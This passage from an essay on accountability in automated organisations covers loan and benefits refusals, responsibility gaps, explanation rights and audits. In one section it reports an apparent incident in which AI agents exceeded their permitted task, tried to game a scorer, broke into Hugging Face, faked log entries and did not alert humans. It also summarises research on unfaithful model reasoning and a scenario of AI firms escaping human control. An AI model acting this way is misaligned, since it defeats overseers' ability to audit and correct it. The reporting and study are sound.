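Before the bank adopted the model, the head of lending saw a test on 10,000 past customers who had qualified and repaid. The model would have refused 400 of them, so if 25,000 similar people apply in a year, she should expect about 1,000 wrong refusals. Nobody at the bank could have known that this nurse would be one of them. The test result still seems to help settle who is responsible, though Matthias says that a statistic of this kind doesn't, because it is no guarantee against a particular error. We blame a man who drives through a village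 at 90 miles an hour even though he can't say whom he will hit.

However, the 400 refusals don't prove that the head of lending did anything wrong. If the bank's staff used to refuse 700 such customers in 10,000, she has made mistakes like this one rarer. Matthias accepts that some harm is nobody's fault. If a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay cause a technician on Earth to steer a vehicle on Mars into a hole, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Anyone who calls the nurse's refusal a responsibility gap has to explain how it differs from the accident on Mars.

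The claim that nobody has enough control is also weaker for the bank than for the lift. Matthias thinks useful machines must keep learning while they work, and a lift may need to adapt when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. But a bank can keep its model fixed until someone has tested the next version, and it can send disputed refusals to a member of staff. Matthias rejects having an expert check every result because some machines are needed where no expert is available, such as one that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area. The bank does have experts, and only some of the customers it refuses will ask for one to review the decision.

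Matthias says little about whether the machine could be responsible. A few philosophers would treat robots as moral agents, but blaming the bank's model would achieve nothing. Engineers can repair the model by retraining it, but this doesn't punish it.

The argument for a gap in responsibility is strongest when careful people have tested a model, monitored it and offered appeals, and the model still goes wrong in a way nobody had reason to expect. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case leaves a gap and, if it does, whether that matters.

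### The people who chose the machine

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They distinguish a system's operators from its "enablers", the people who make its operation possible, such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is to blame because he could have stayed out of the car. The earlier choice can also be someone else's, so a man who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash even though another person was driving. Similarly, the loan officer who passes on the model's refusal may have an excuse, but the head of lending who never had the model tested on agency workers may not.

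Some critics worry that companies will use machines to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so. Their reply covers deliberate evasion, but the head of lending may never have thought about agency workers. To decide whether she should have, we need to know what a careful lender would have checked.

A decision may also have many enablers, including the firm that sold the model, the analysts who chose its data and the board that approved it. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap comes down to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group can be responsible. If so, pointing to the enablers only moves the search for a responsible person to an earlier stage.

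A person could instead take on responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Responsibility Before Freedom* suggests that users grant a machine their own right to act, so that it acts on their behalf. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, recalls his earlier proposal with Ryan Tonkens that a person could agree in advance to accept blame for what a robot does. The bank could name a director who answers for every refusal, and the nurse would know whom to complain to. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. A director who had taken every reasonable precaution would be more like an insurer, who answers for a loss without being at fault.

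### Does a gap matter?

The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that machines may create responsibility gaps but that people need not worry much about them. According to Champagne, Königs holds that a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. If the head of lending was negligent, she is still to blame, so she still has a reason to be careful.

Champagne objects that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is a problem by definition. If it is good to be able to hold people responsible, it is bad to be unable to. But something bad by definition can still be minor. Champagne also argues that nobody can trace a truly autonomous robot's actions to its maker's negligence, but he means a robot with something like free will, and he accepts that nobody has built one. The bank's model learned to distrust irregular pay from data that people gave it, so Königs has the better argument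 about the bank.

However, Königs's argument works in practice only if negligence is discovered. The nurse has a refusal letter but not the bank's test results. If nobody outside the bank can see those results, the head of lending has less reason to be careful. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separate the question of whether anyone is responsible from the difficulty of finding out who is. In the public scandals, finding out often took years.

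Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, doubt that the problem is really about technology. They think it reflects an older dispute, which better software won't settle. The dispute is over whether people are responsible because attitudes such as resentment towards them make sense, or whether those attitudes make sense because the people are already responsible.

### From blame to control

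Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame any human. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone. The argument works against this definition, but not against the weaker claim that people may feel someone should be responsible when nobody is.

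Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this feeling often comes from comparing machines with adults. If a loan officer had refused the nurse because he distrusted agency workers, she could blame him, so it seems that there must be as much blame when a model refuses her. They think a young child is a better comparison, since neither a child nor a model can fully respond to moral reasons. When a toddler breaks a vase, people may ask what the parents were doing, but they don't think some blame is left unassigned.

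Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A loan officer can learn that agencies pay nurses irregularly and see that it would be unfair to hold this against the nurses. The model can refuse the nurse without being able to consider any of this. The bank could narrow the gap by improving the model, by giving staff time and authority to overrule it, or by letting it approve loans but not refuse them. The bank could take any of these steps before the model refuses anyone, even if philosophers still disagree about blame.

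How much control the model needs depends on how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. The sober driver isn't to blame, because the risk she imposed was acceptable. The comparison doesn't establish whether 400 wrong refusals in 10,000 are acceptable for the bank, or who has the right to decide. It also gives the nurse no remedy if her refusal falls within the limit.

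### Blaming the bank

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) suggests that organisations can themselves be responsible. List defines an agent as something that has, and acts on, something like beliefs and goals. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit. List argues that if the best explanations require this assumption, we have provisional reason to accept it as true. The discursive dilemma supports his argument by showing that a group can reach a conclusion its members reject.

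An agent of this kind isn't necessarily a moral agent, because a moral agent can also reason about right and wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a group might respond only to its own interests. If the bank's committees consider only profits and fines, the bank may be no more suitable a target for blame than its model. A bank is more plausibly a moral agent if it has a complaints panel that can reverse a refusal because it was unfair. Oddly, this means a bank could make itself a less suitable target for blame by automating its complaints panel, although the people who decided to automate it would still have to answer for that decision.

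List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers build them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, calls the requirement to build moral agents too demanding. It adds that transferring liability to a group can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

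Even if the bank deserves blame, blaming it might not change what anyone does. If the bank is fined, its shareholders lose money, while the head of lending may already work elsewhere. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. Such a firm would compare the fine with the savings. If the model saves £2 million a year and the only penalty is a single £500,000 fine, the bank will keep the model. Fines may have even less effect on public bodies. When the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority, the money came from the public.

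Blame is more likely to work if it affects people who can change the model, for instance when customers leave and the board cuts a manager's bonus. *What Works?* (2016), a review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on deterring corporate crime, found mixed results for single measures and stronger effects when authorities combined several. That research concerns laws, penalties and inspections, so it doesn't show what blame achieves without them.

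### Whom people blame

Madeleine Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating a system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of the cases in her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude at night, which they had little practice doing. One of them pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and within five minutes the plane hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

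French investigators criticised the crew's actions but also pointed to their training and the cockpit's design. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although the pilots had less practice because of automation and then had to take control at the worst moment. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but her argument requires only that people blamed them more than their control over the situation justified. She chose a few well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how often this happens.

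*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from experiments about cars that a human and a machine drive together. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, participants blamed the human more.

Other experiments suggest that automation can weaken blame. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023). Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. This was apparently because they saw the algorithm as less prejudiced. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees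 did.

The participants were right that an algorithm doesn't despise women, but a company that keeps using a discriminatory test still bears some responsibility. We can overlook that responsibility if we assign blame only by motive. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, describe a similar difficulty in science, where the rules separate honest errors from deliberate or reckless ones. Because an AI system has no intentions that an investigator could prove, people could label all its mistakes honest errors.

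In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether observers blame a human reviewer less when AI does more of the work. They randomly assigned 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to read one of three descriptions of a fictional legal decision, 100 for each. In every version, the decision gave too little weight to mitigating information, and the outcome was inappropriate. Participants then rated how responsible the reviewer and the AI were, from 1 to 7.

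| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

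The reviewer's rating was 1.69 points lower when the AI did most of the analysis than when it only organised documents, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. The choice of description accounts for about 39 per cent of the variation in the reviewer's ratings and 72 per cent in the AI's. Most of the reviewer's drop, 1.12 points, already appeared when the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer was free to reject. The benefits clerk is also formally free to reject recommendations, but her workload makes her more like the reviewer who mainly confirms.

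Participants may have judged fairly, because a reviewer who can do less deserves less blame. Liu and Li changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered. They also asked only about the reviewer and the AI, so any participants who thought the court or the software's developer was responsible couldn't say so in their ratings.

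### The nearest person, or nobody

Blame can therefore fall on the nearest person or fade. Which happens seems to depend partly on whether someone visibly did something wrong. The Air France co-pilot pulled back on the controls, whereas the reviewer working with Liu and Li's most active AI had little to do and could go wrong mainly by missing an error. Motive also matters, because people can condemn a pilot for carelessness without thinking he meant harm, but their outrage at discrimination depends partly on seeing prejudice behind it.

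Observers also need to know how much the person could control. Liu and Li's participants read exactly what the reviewer could do, but the public knew far less about what the sub-postmasters who used Horizon could control. Unlike participants in an experiment, an organisation that might itself be at fault has a reason to blame the operator.

The operator may assign blame differently from everyone else. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who see an AI system as an agent tend to shift blame from themselves to it. A clerk could sincerely blame the software for a refusal while the applicant blames her. But these explanations come from comparing very different cases. A better test would describe the same wrong refusal to everyone and vary only whether they see the clerk's name on the letter and whether they learn how many files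 she had to handle.

Short written scenarios like these, called vignettes, are good for such comparisons because random assignment makes it likely that any difference in the answers comes from the description. They are much worse at predicting how a newspaper, an employer or a tribunal would treat a real clerk. Participants lose nothing by judging harshly or leniently, and Liu and Li's were young non-experts from one city. Some of the study's questions nearly repeated the descriptions. For example, people who had just read that the reviewer could override the AI then rated whether she could. The researchers left out 18 of 318 candidates and can't establish why they dropped each one, or whether they had already assigned any to a description.

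A vignette may also make crumple zones look rarer than they are, because its readers learn at the start how little the reviewer could do. The nurse has only the bank's letter, and if the loan officer's name is on it, she may reasonably blame him. To judge him fairly, she would need to know what the model did and whether he could have overruled it, and the bank holds most of that information.

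## Can outsiders find out why an automated organisation decided as it did?

When a bank refuses a nurse's loan application, she can reread the letter, ring the helpline and perhaps complain to a regulator. Whether she learns the reason depends on why it is hard to find out. The bank may be hiding how its model works, she may lack the training to understand it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to translate into reasons.

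### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in software that classifies or ranks people. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, for instance to stop competitors from copying them or applicants from gaming them. Other systems are opaque because few people can read code. Machine-learning models are opaque in a third way, even to a specialist with full access, because they don't divide a problem up as a person would. One of Burrell's examples is a program that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the program has no separate step for either, so its weights don't give a reason for reading a shape as a 6.

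The remedy depends on why the nurse can't understand the bank's decision. If the bank conceals that its model uses the regularity of her pay, a court can order it to tell her. If it sends her 3,000 lines of code instead, she needs someone such as a journalist or a programmer at an advice centre to explain them. If the model combines 800 pieces of information, neither disclosing the code nor explaining it will give her a simple reason. The bank could then test how the result changes when it alters her details, or replace the model with a simpler one, which might make more mistakes.

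People can easily choose the wrong remedy. Better methods for explaining complex models would have done little for the victims of Robodebt or Horizon, who mainly needed information that people were withholding. Burrell's categories describe software, so they leave out reasons nobody wrote down. An applicant could understand every line of the benefits office's program and still not know why somebody set the pass mark at 45.

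### What European law lets people ask

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, deals mainly with secrecy. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble.

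The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to settle who had decided to refuse a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

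In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't decided anything. The ruling closes one accountability sink by attributing the decision to the company that knows how the score was calculated.

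The ruling may also help the man with the damaged spine. The benefits office could argue that no refusal is solely automated because its clerk makes the decision. If she confirms nearly every score, he could reply that she draws strongly on them. But the Court was considering a score that one company sold to another, and it didn't say how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as hers.

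In February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

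The Court suggested that a company might satisfy this duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the nurse that its model would have approved her loan if her pay had arrived on the same day each month. This addresses the problems of both secrecy and technical language, and it works even when nobody can describe the whole model. However, several such explanations may be true of the same refusal. The model might also have approved her if she had asked for £6,500 instead of £8,000. If the bank tells her only about the amount, she will not learn that its model penalises agency workers.

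The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, so the clerk's button would matter less. Article 86 covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, credit and jobs. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The man will have to wait, though, because an amendment that The National Law Review reported as taking effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

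All these rights depend on a person knowing that software was involved, asking about it, and being able to judge the answer. Under these rights, only people already adversely affected by a decision get the kind of explanation Vredenburgh wants, and they get it one case at a time.

### What Canada disclosed about its visa software

Canada publishes a good deal about its automated systems before anyone asks. Federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards a system needs. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of the software that sorts temporary visa applications with what applicants wrote about the process on Reddit.

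The government disclosed that the software sorts applications by complexity. It can approve routine applicants' eligibility but can't refuse anyone, and an officer still checks every applicant for other grounds of refusal. Canada's National Research Council, which reviewed the software independently, added that the model is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. The reviewers praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex models as well. The immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

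The disclosure gave far less detail about the model's criteria. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk invite a long written answer, and it provides little information about which factors the software uses or what makes an application complex. It mentions tests for bias, an audit trail and a log of overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

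Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. They used a program to group the posts by topic, then closely read three groups about temporary visas, about 5 per cent of the collection. One person described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter gave insufficient finances as a reason, and the poster asked whether that amount was not enough.

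Other users answered such questions by comparing cases. They advised applicants to prove that they owned property, bring a letter from an employer granting leave, and avoid any sign that they wanted to stay permanently. One user reported that the official waiting time estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and another that a decision had just arrived after 270. People asked whether a US visa would speed up the process, or whether a family should apply together. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that a second refusal would hurt their later chances.

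Applicants can get a rough idea of what officers want from this kind of research. It works best for common cases, because someone with an unusual history may find nobody to compare herself with. Das and colleagues add that people who guess at the criteria may misleadingly present their circumstances to fit them, which gives officers more to check and could delay later applicants.

The assessment is organised around questions that an auditor with access to the internal material could ask, such as whether the department tested the model, recorded changes to it and left refusals to human staff. An applicant wants to know how much money is enough, how long she will wait and what to change if she applies again, but the assessment doesn't include this information. The department chose a model simple enough for a person to follow but withheld most of the explanation, so the model's complexity was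 not the main obstacle.

One of its safeguards makes explanation harder. Officers don't know the sorting rules or see the software's analysis, so that neither can influence their decisions. This protects them from the automation bias that affected the radiologists, but an officer who refuses an applicant can't tell her why the software didn't treat her application as routine.

The study doesn't show that automation made visa decisions more obscure. Officers, not the sorting software, refuse applicants, and an office without computers could also send a vague letter about insufficient funds. Das and colleagues had no earlier posts from a manual system for comparison, and people who post on Reddit may be more worried or more confused than other applicants. Officials also have a reason to keep some rules secret, because anyone who knew the exact rules for a routine application could tailor a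 false application to fit them, but that doesn't justify leaving an honest applicant to guess how much money would have been enough.

### Is a program easier to question than a person?

It may be harder to find out why a person made a decision than why an algorithm did. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination by a person is often hard to prove, because people can lie about their motives and may not know them. A loan officer who is asked why he refused the nurse may give only a respectable reason that he thought of later.

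Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. A training program learns from past data, and people decide which data it uses and what it tries to predict. It produces a screening program, which scores new applicants. If a bank keeps records of both, investigators can ask whether somebody chose biased data or a bad prediction target, and they can run the screening program on any applicant, real or imaginary.

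For example, auditors could take 5,000 applications that the bank's model refused, change irregular pay to monthly pay, leave everything else the same and run them again. If the model now approved 600, the auditors would know that irregular pay had made the difference in those 600 refusals. They couldn't test a loan officer this way, because he would get tired, recognise the files and behave better while being watched.

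Researchers can test human organisations too, but more crudely. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers nearly 5,000 invented CVs with names that sounded either white or Black. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more invitations to interview. This was strong evidence of discrimination among employers generally, but it couldn't show why a particular manager had ignored a particular CV. The bank's auditors, by contrast, could test an individual decision by rerunning the nurse's own application.

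Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a broader case for traceability. Weber's bureaucracy used rules and files partly to make officials' conduct predictable and open to inspection. Digital systems can continue this by keeping complete, searchable records of procedures, decisions and who was accountable for them. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when it lets responsibility disappear because people wrongly treat the AI system as a moral agent. They argue that such sinks result from choices about how to design the software and the institution, and are not an inevitable effect of AI.

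Schmitz and Bryson also argue that officials don't need to know how a model works internally. An official can check whether it does its job, just as she relies on colleagues without knowing what happens in their brains. If an AI system marks the points on which two documents disagree, she can read the marked passages and see whether they do. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy if people can read both the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

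A decision can be easy to read but hard to check, so that conclusion is too strong. The clerk can read the word "refuse" at once, but she may need half an hour with the surgeon's letter and the physiotherapist's note to find out whether it is right. Checking works well when it takes much less effort than doing the task from scratch, as it does with the two documents, but it saves her little when judging the answer is itself the task.

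Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also holds only under certain conditions, and they accept that much depends on what the law requires companies to record. The bank must have kept the version of the model that refused the nurse, along with her data as they stood that day. This is difficult because the bank's model keeps adjusting itself. The auditors also need to choose their tests carefully. If they change an applicant's recorded nationality but leave her name and address alone, the model may still infer her original nationality from them, and the test will then understate how much nationality matters.

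Someone independent must also be able to run the tests. Fujitsu had digital records of Horizon's faults for years, but Seema Misra couldn't benefit from them while her lawyers had no access. Schmitz and Bryson themselves stress that digital systems don't automatically produce the records that accountability requires or protect them from alteration. They add that the belief that AI is unavoidably opaque can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that thinks AI can't be accountable may buy an unaccountable system.

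Even with perfect tests, auditors can learn only what a program does, not why the organisation wanted it to do that. Software makes an organisation easier to understand when the question is about a calculation that outsiders can rerun.

### What 1,200 agents left behind

AI agents are a harder test, because they can leave enormous records of their actions and written reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking-skills test. Each was supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as having "built an organization", with a hierarchy and assigned jobs.

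Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

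In some respects the investigators could attribute actions better than an inquiry into a human office could. They could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They could also follow instructions from agent to agent. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that began with it.

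The records also made the purpose fairly clear. Many agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They believed it would read their transcripts to check that they had found the answer in the permitted way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, which means that much of the agents' effort went into evading something that didn't exist. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' past work. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

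Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The agents had their own problems with attribution. One admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, though at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. They also had a veto system, which didn't always work. One agent announced an important step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. An investigator who saw only that nobody had objected might mistake this for agreement, just as the benefits office's records make the clerk's glance look like a review.

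About 7 per cent of the transcripts used as evidence contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. They also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If each had two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

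The AI readers could be too generous to the agents they described. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second reader suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the readers had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They thought a person with enough time would have done better, but no person could have done the work in the time available.

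### Reasons that the records could not supply

The investigation's terms, which METR agreed with OpenAI, excluded the questions of how training had produced agents that behaved this way and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigations of the first question, preferably by independent researchers. The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, so they couldn't apply Kleinberg and colleagues' method to it by changing its instructions and seeing whether it behaved differently.

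Outsiders also could not learn from the agents' messages why people made their decisions. OpenAI had begun a security investigation on 5 July, after earlier agents caused an outage, and approved restarting the experiments on 7 July. The transcripts show what the agents did next, but not why anyone thought it was safe to restart. To find that out, outsiders would need records of what people told each other, as with Robodebt.

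OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that an investigation on these terms shouldn't count as independent, since the company could refuse access next time. The objection doesn't disprove the findings, but outsiders can't get the transcripts needed to check them.

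A model's written reasoning also may not give its real reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, and the July evidence is stronger than a single explanation given afterwards, because the agents' reasoning fitted what they did and what they told each other over several days. But the agents may still have been influenced by things none of them wrote down.

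Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now examines such reasoning much more closely, along with the tools agents use. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. If that continues, investigators of a later incident could have just as many transcripts but learn less from them.

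Messages between agents may also become harder to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the possible failures of groups of agents. Reid and colleagues also warn that the agents may overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. The July messages were already somewhat hard to read. The agent that confessed to impersonation wrote "I_accidentally_impersonated_and_triggered_node4_due_handle_confusion", which is recognisably English but means little to anyone who doesn't know what node4 was. The investigators often needed a lot of surrounding context to interpret a message.

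Readers of the METR investigation disagreed about how soon this will defeat human investigators. One thought the agents' reasoning was becoming less clear but was still reasonably easy to follow, and suggested that companies could train models to write more clearly. Another was less worried about strange language than about plans spread across many agents, since each transcript might look harmless on its own. Clearer writing wouldn't solve that problem, because an investigator would still have to work out which of the many transcripts belonged together.

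## What changes when few people are left inside the organisation?

As far as investigators could tell, none of the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face warned a person about it. An employee who saw her colleagues break into another company might have told somebody, although reporting it is not in anyone's job description. When an organisation automates its employees' tasks, it may lose, without noticing, the other useful things they did.

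### Staff as a check on their leaders

Employees can refuse to carry out a decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. He judged that the warning was false and did not report an attack. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses him as an example of the moral courage that an organisation loses when software replaces its decision-makers.

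Employees can also leak information. ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees to learn how Cigna denied claims in bulk. Employees also know things that nobody has written down. A retiring clerk may tell her successor that one local surgeon always writes hopeful letters, so it is worth ringing him before refusing one of his patients.

A large staff also slows down changes in policy. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, compare civil servants to ballast, because their numbers and long careers make it hard for a government to change direction quickly. A president's order often has little effect until civil servants change what they do, and a president who wants obedient civil servants has to dismiss and replace tens of thousands of people. If software did their work, they argue, changing a single instruction could make a welfare programme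 favour one group over another.

Suppose a minister secretly tells the benefits office to refuse more applicants from towns that voted against her. In an office with 400 clerks, she needs all of them to keep quiet. If each clerk has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If five engineers can carry out the order by changing the software, and each has the same 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The software may be no obstacle, since GPT-4 complied with requests to cheat more than twice as often as people did.

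This calculation makes staff look like a better safeguard than they have often been. Clerks who fear the same manager don't decide independently, and a warning achieves little if nobody acts on it. Fujitsu's engineers knew about bugs in Horizon while courts were convicting sub-postmasters, and Colleen Taylor's warnings didn't stop Robodebt.

Staff can also obstruct orders that are lawful and popular. A minister who won an election by promising a higher disability allowance might meet the same delays as one who wanted to cheat. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help a new government carry out voters' wishes faster. Kulveit and colleagues add that software appeals to governments because, if they can control it, it won't take bribes, build its own power base or defy them out of conviction. Officials also use their discretion to hide things, as when some misled colleagues about Robodebt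 and others blacked out Dutch parents' files.

Slow government can harm the people a good decision would help. If obstruction holds up the higher allowance for two years, the man with the damaged spine goes without it for that time. This weakens the argument that slow governments are preferable because a good leader loses only time while a bad one can do lasting harm. Whether staff are a good check depends on which orders they resist, and there is no reason to expect them always to choose well.

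### The production web

In these examples, the leaders at least control the software. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which they lose control as well. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the "production web", and it develops as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly.
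2. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and it replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that hold back fall behind.
3. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic factories, so together they can operate without any input from other companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these firms have no human workers.
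4. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have helped them understand what the firms were doing.
5. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. This makes it hard to take the firms to court, because competition law looks for harm to consumers. Even the firms' own board members can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
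6. People eventually realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the firms and can't stop them. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

The board members in the fifth step may still have their legal powers, and could perhaps vote to replace the automated chief executive. But they would see the same low prices and healthy accounts whether the firm was working for people or only keeping them content while it needed them. Like the clerk at her screen, they have authority without understanding, but their authority covers a whole company.

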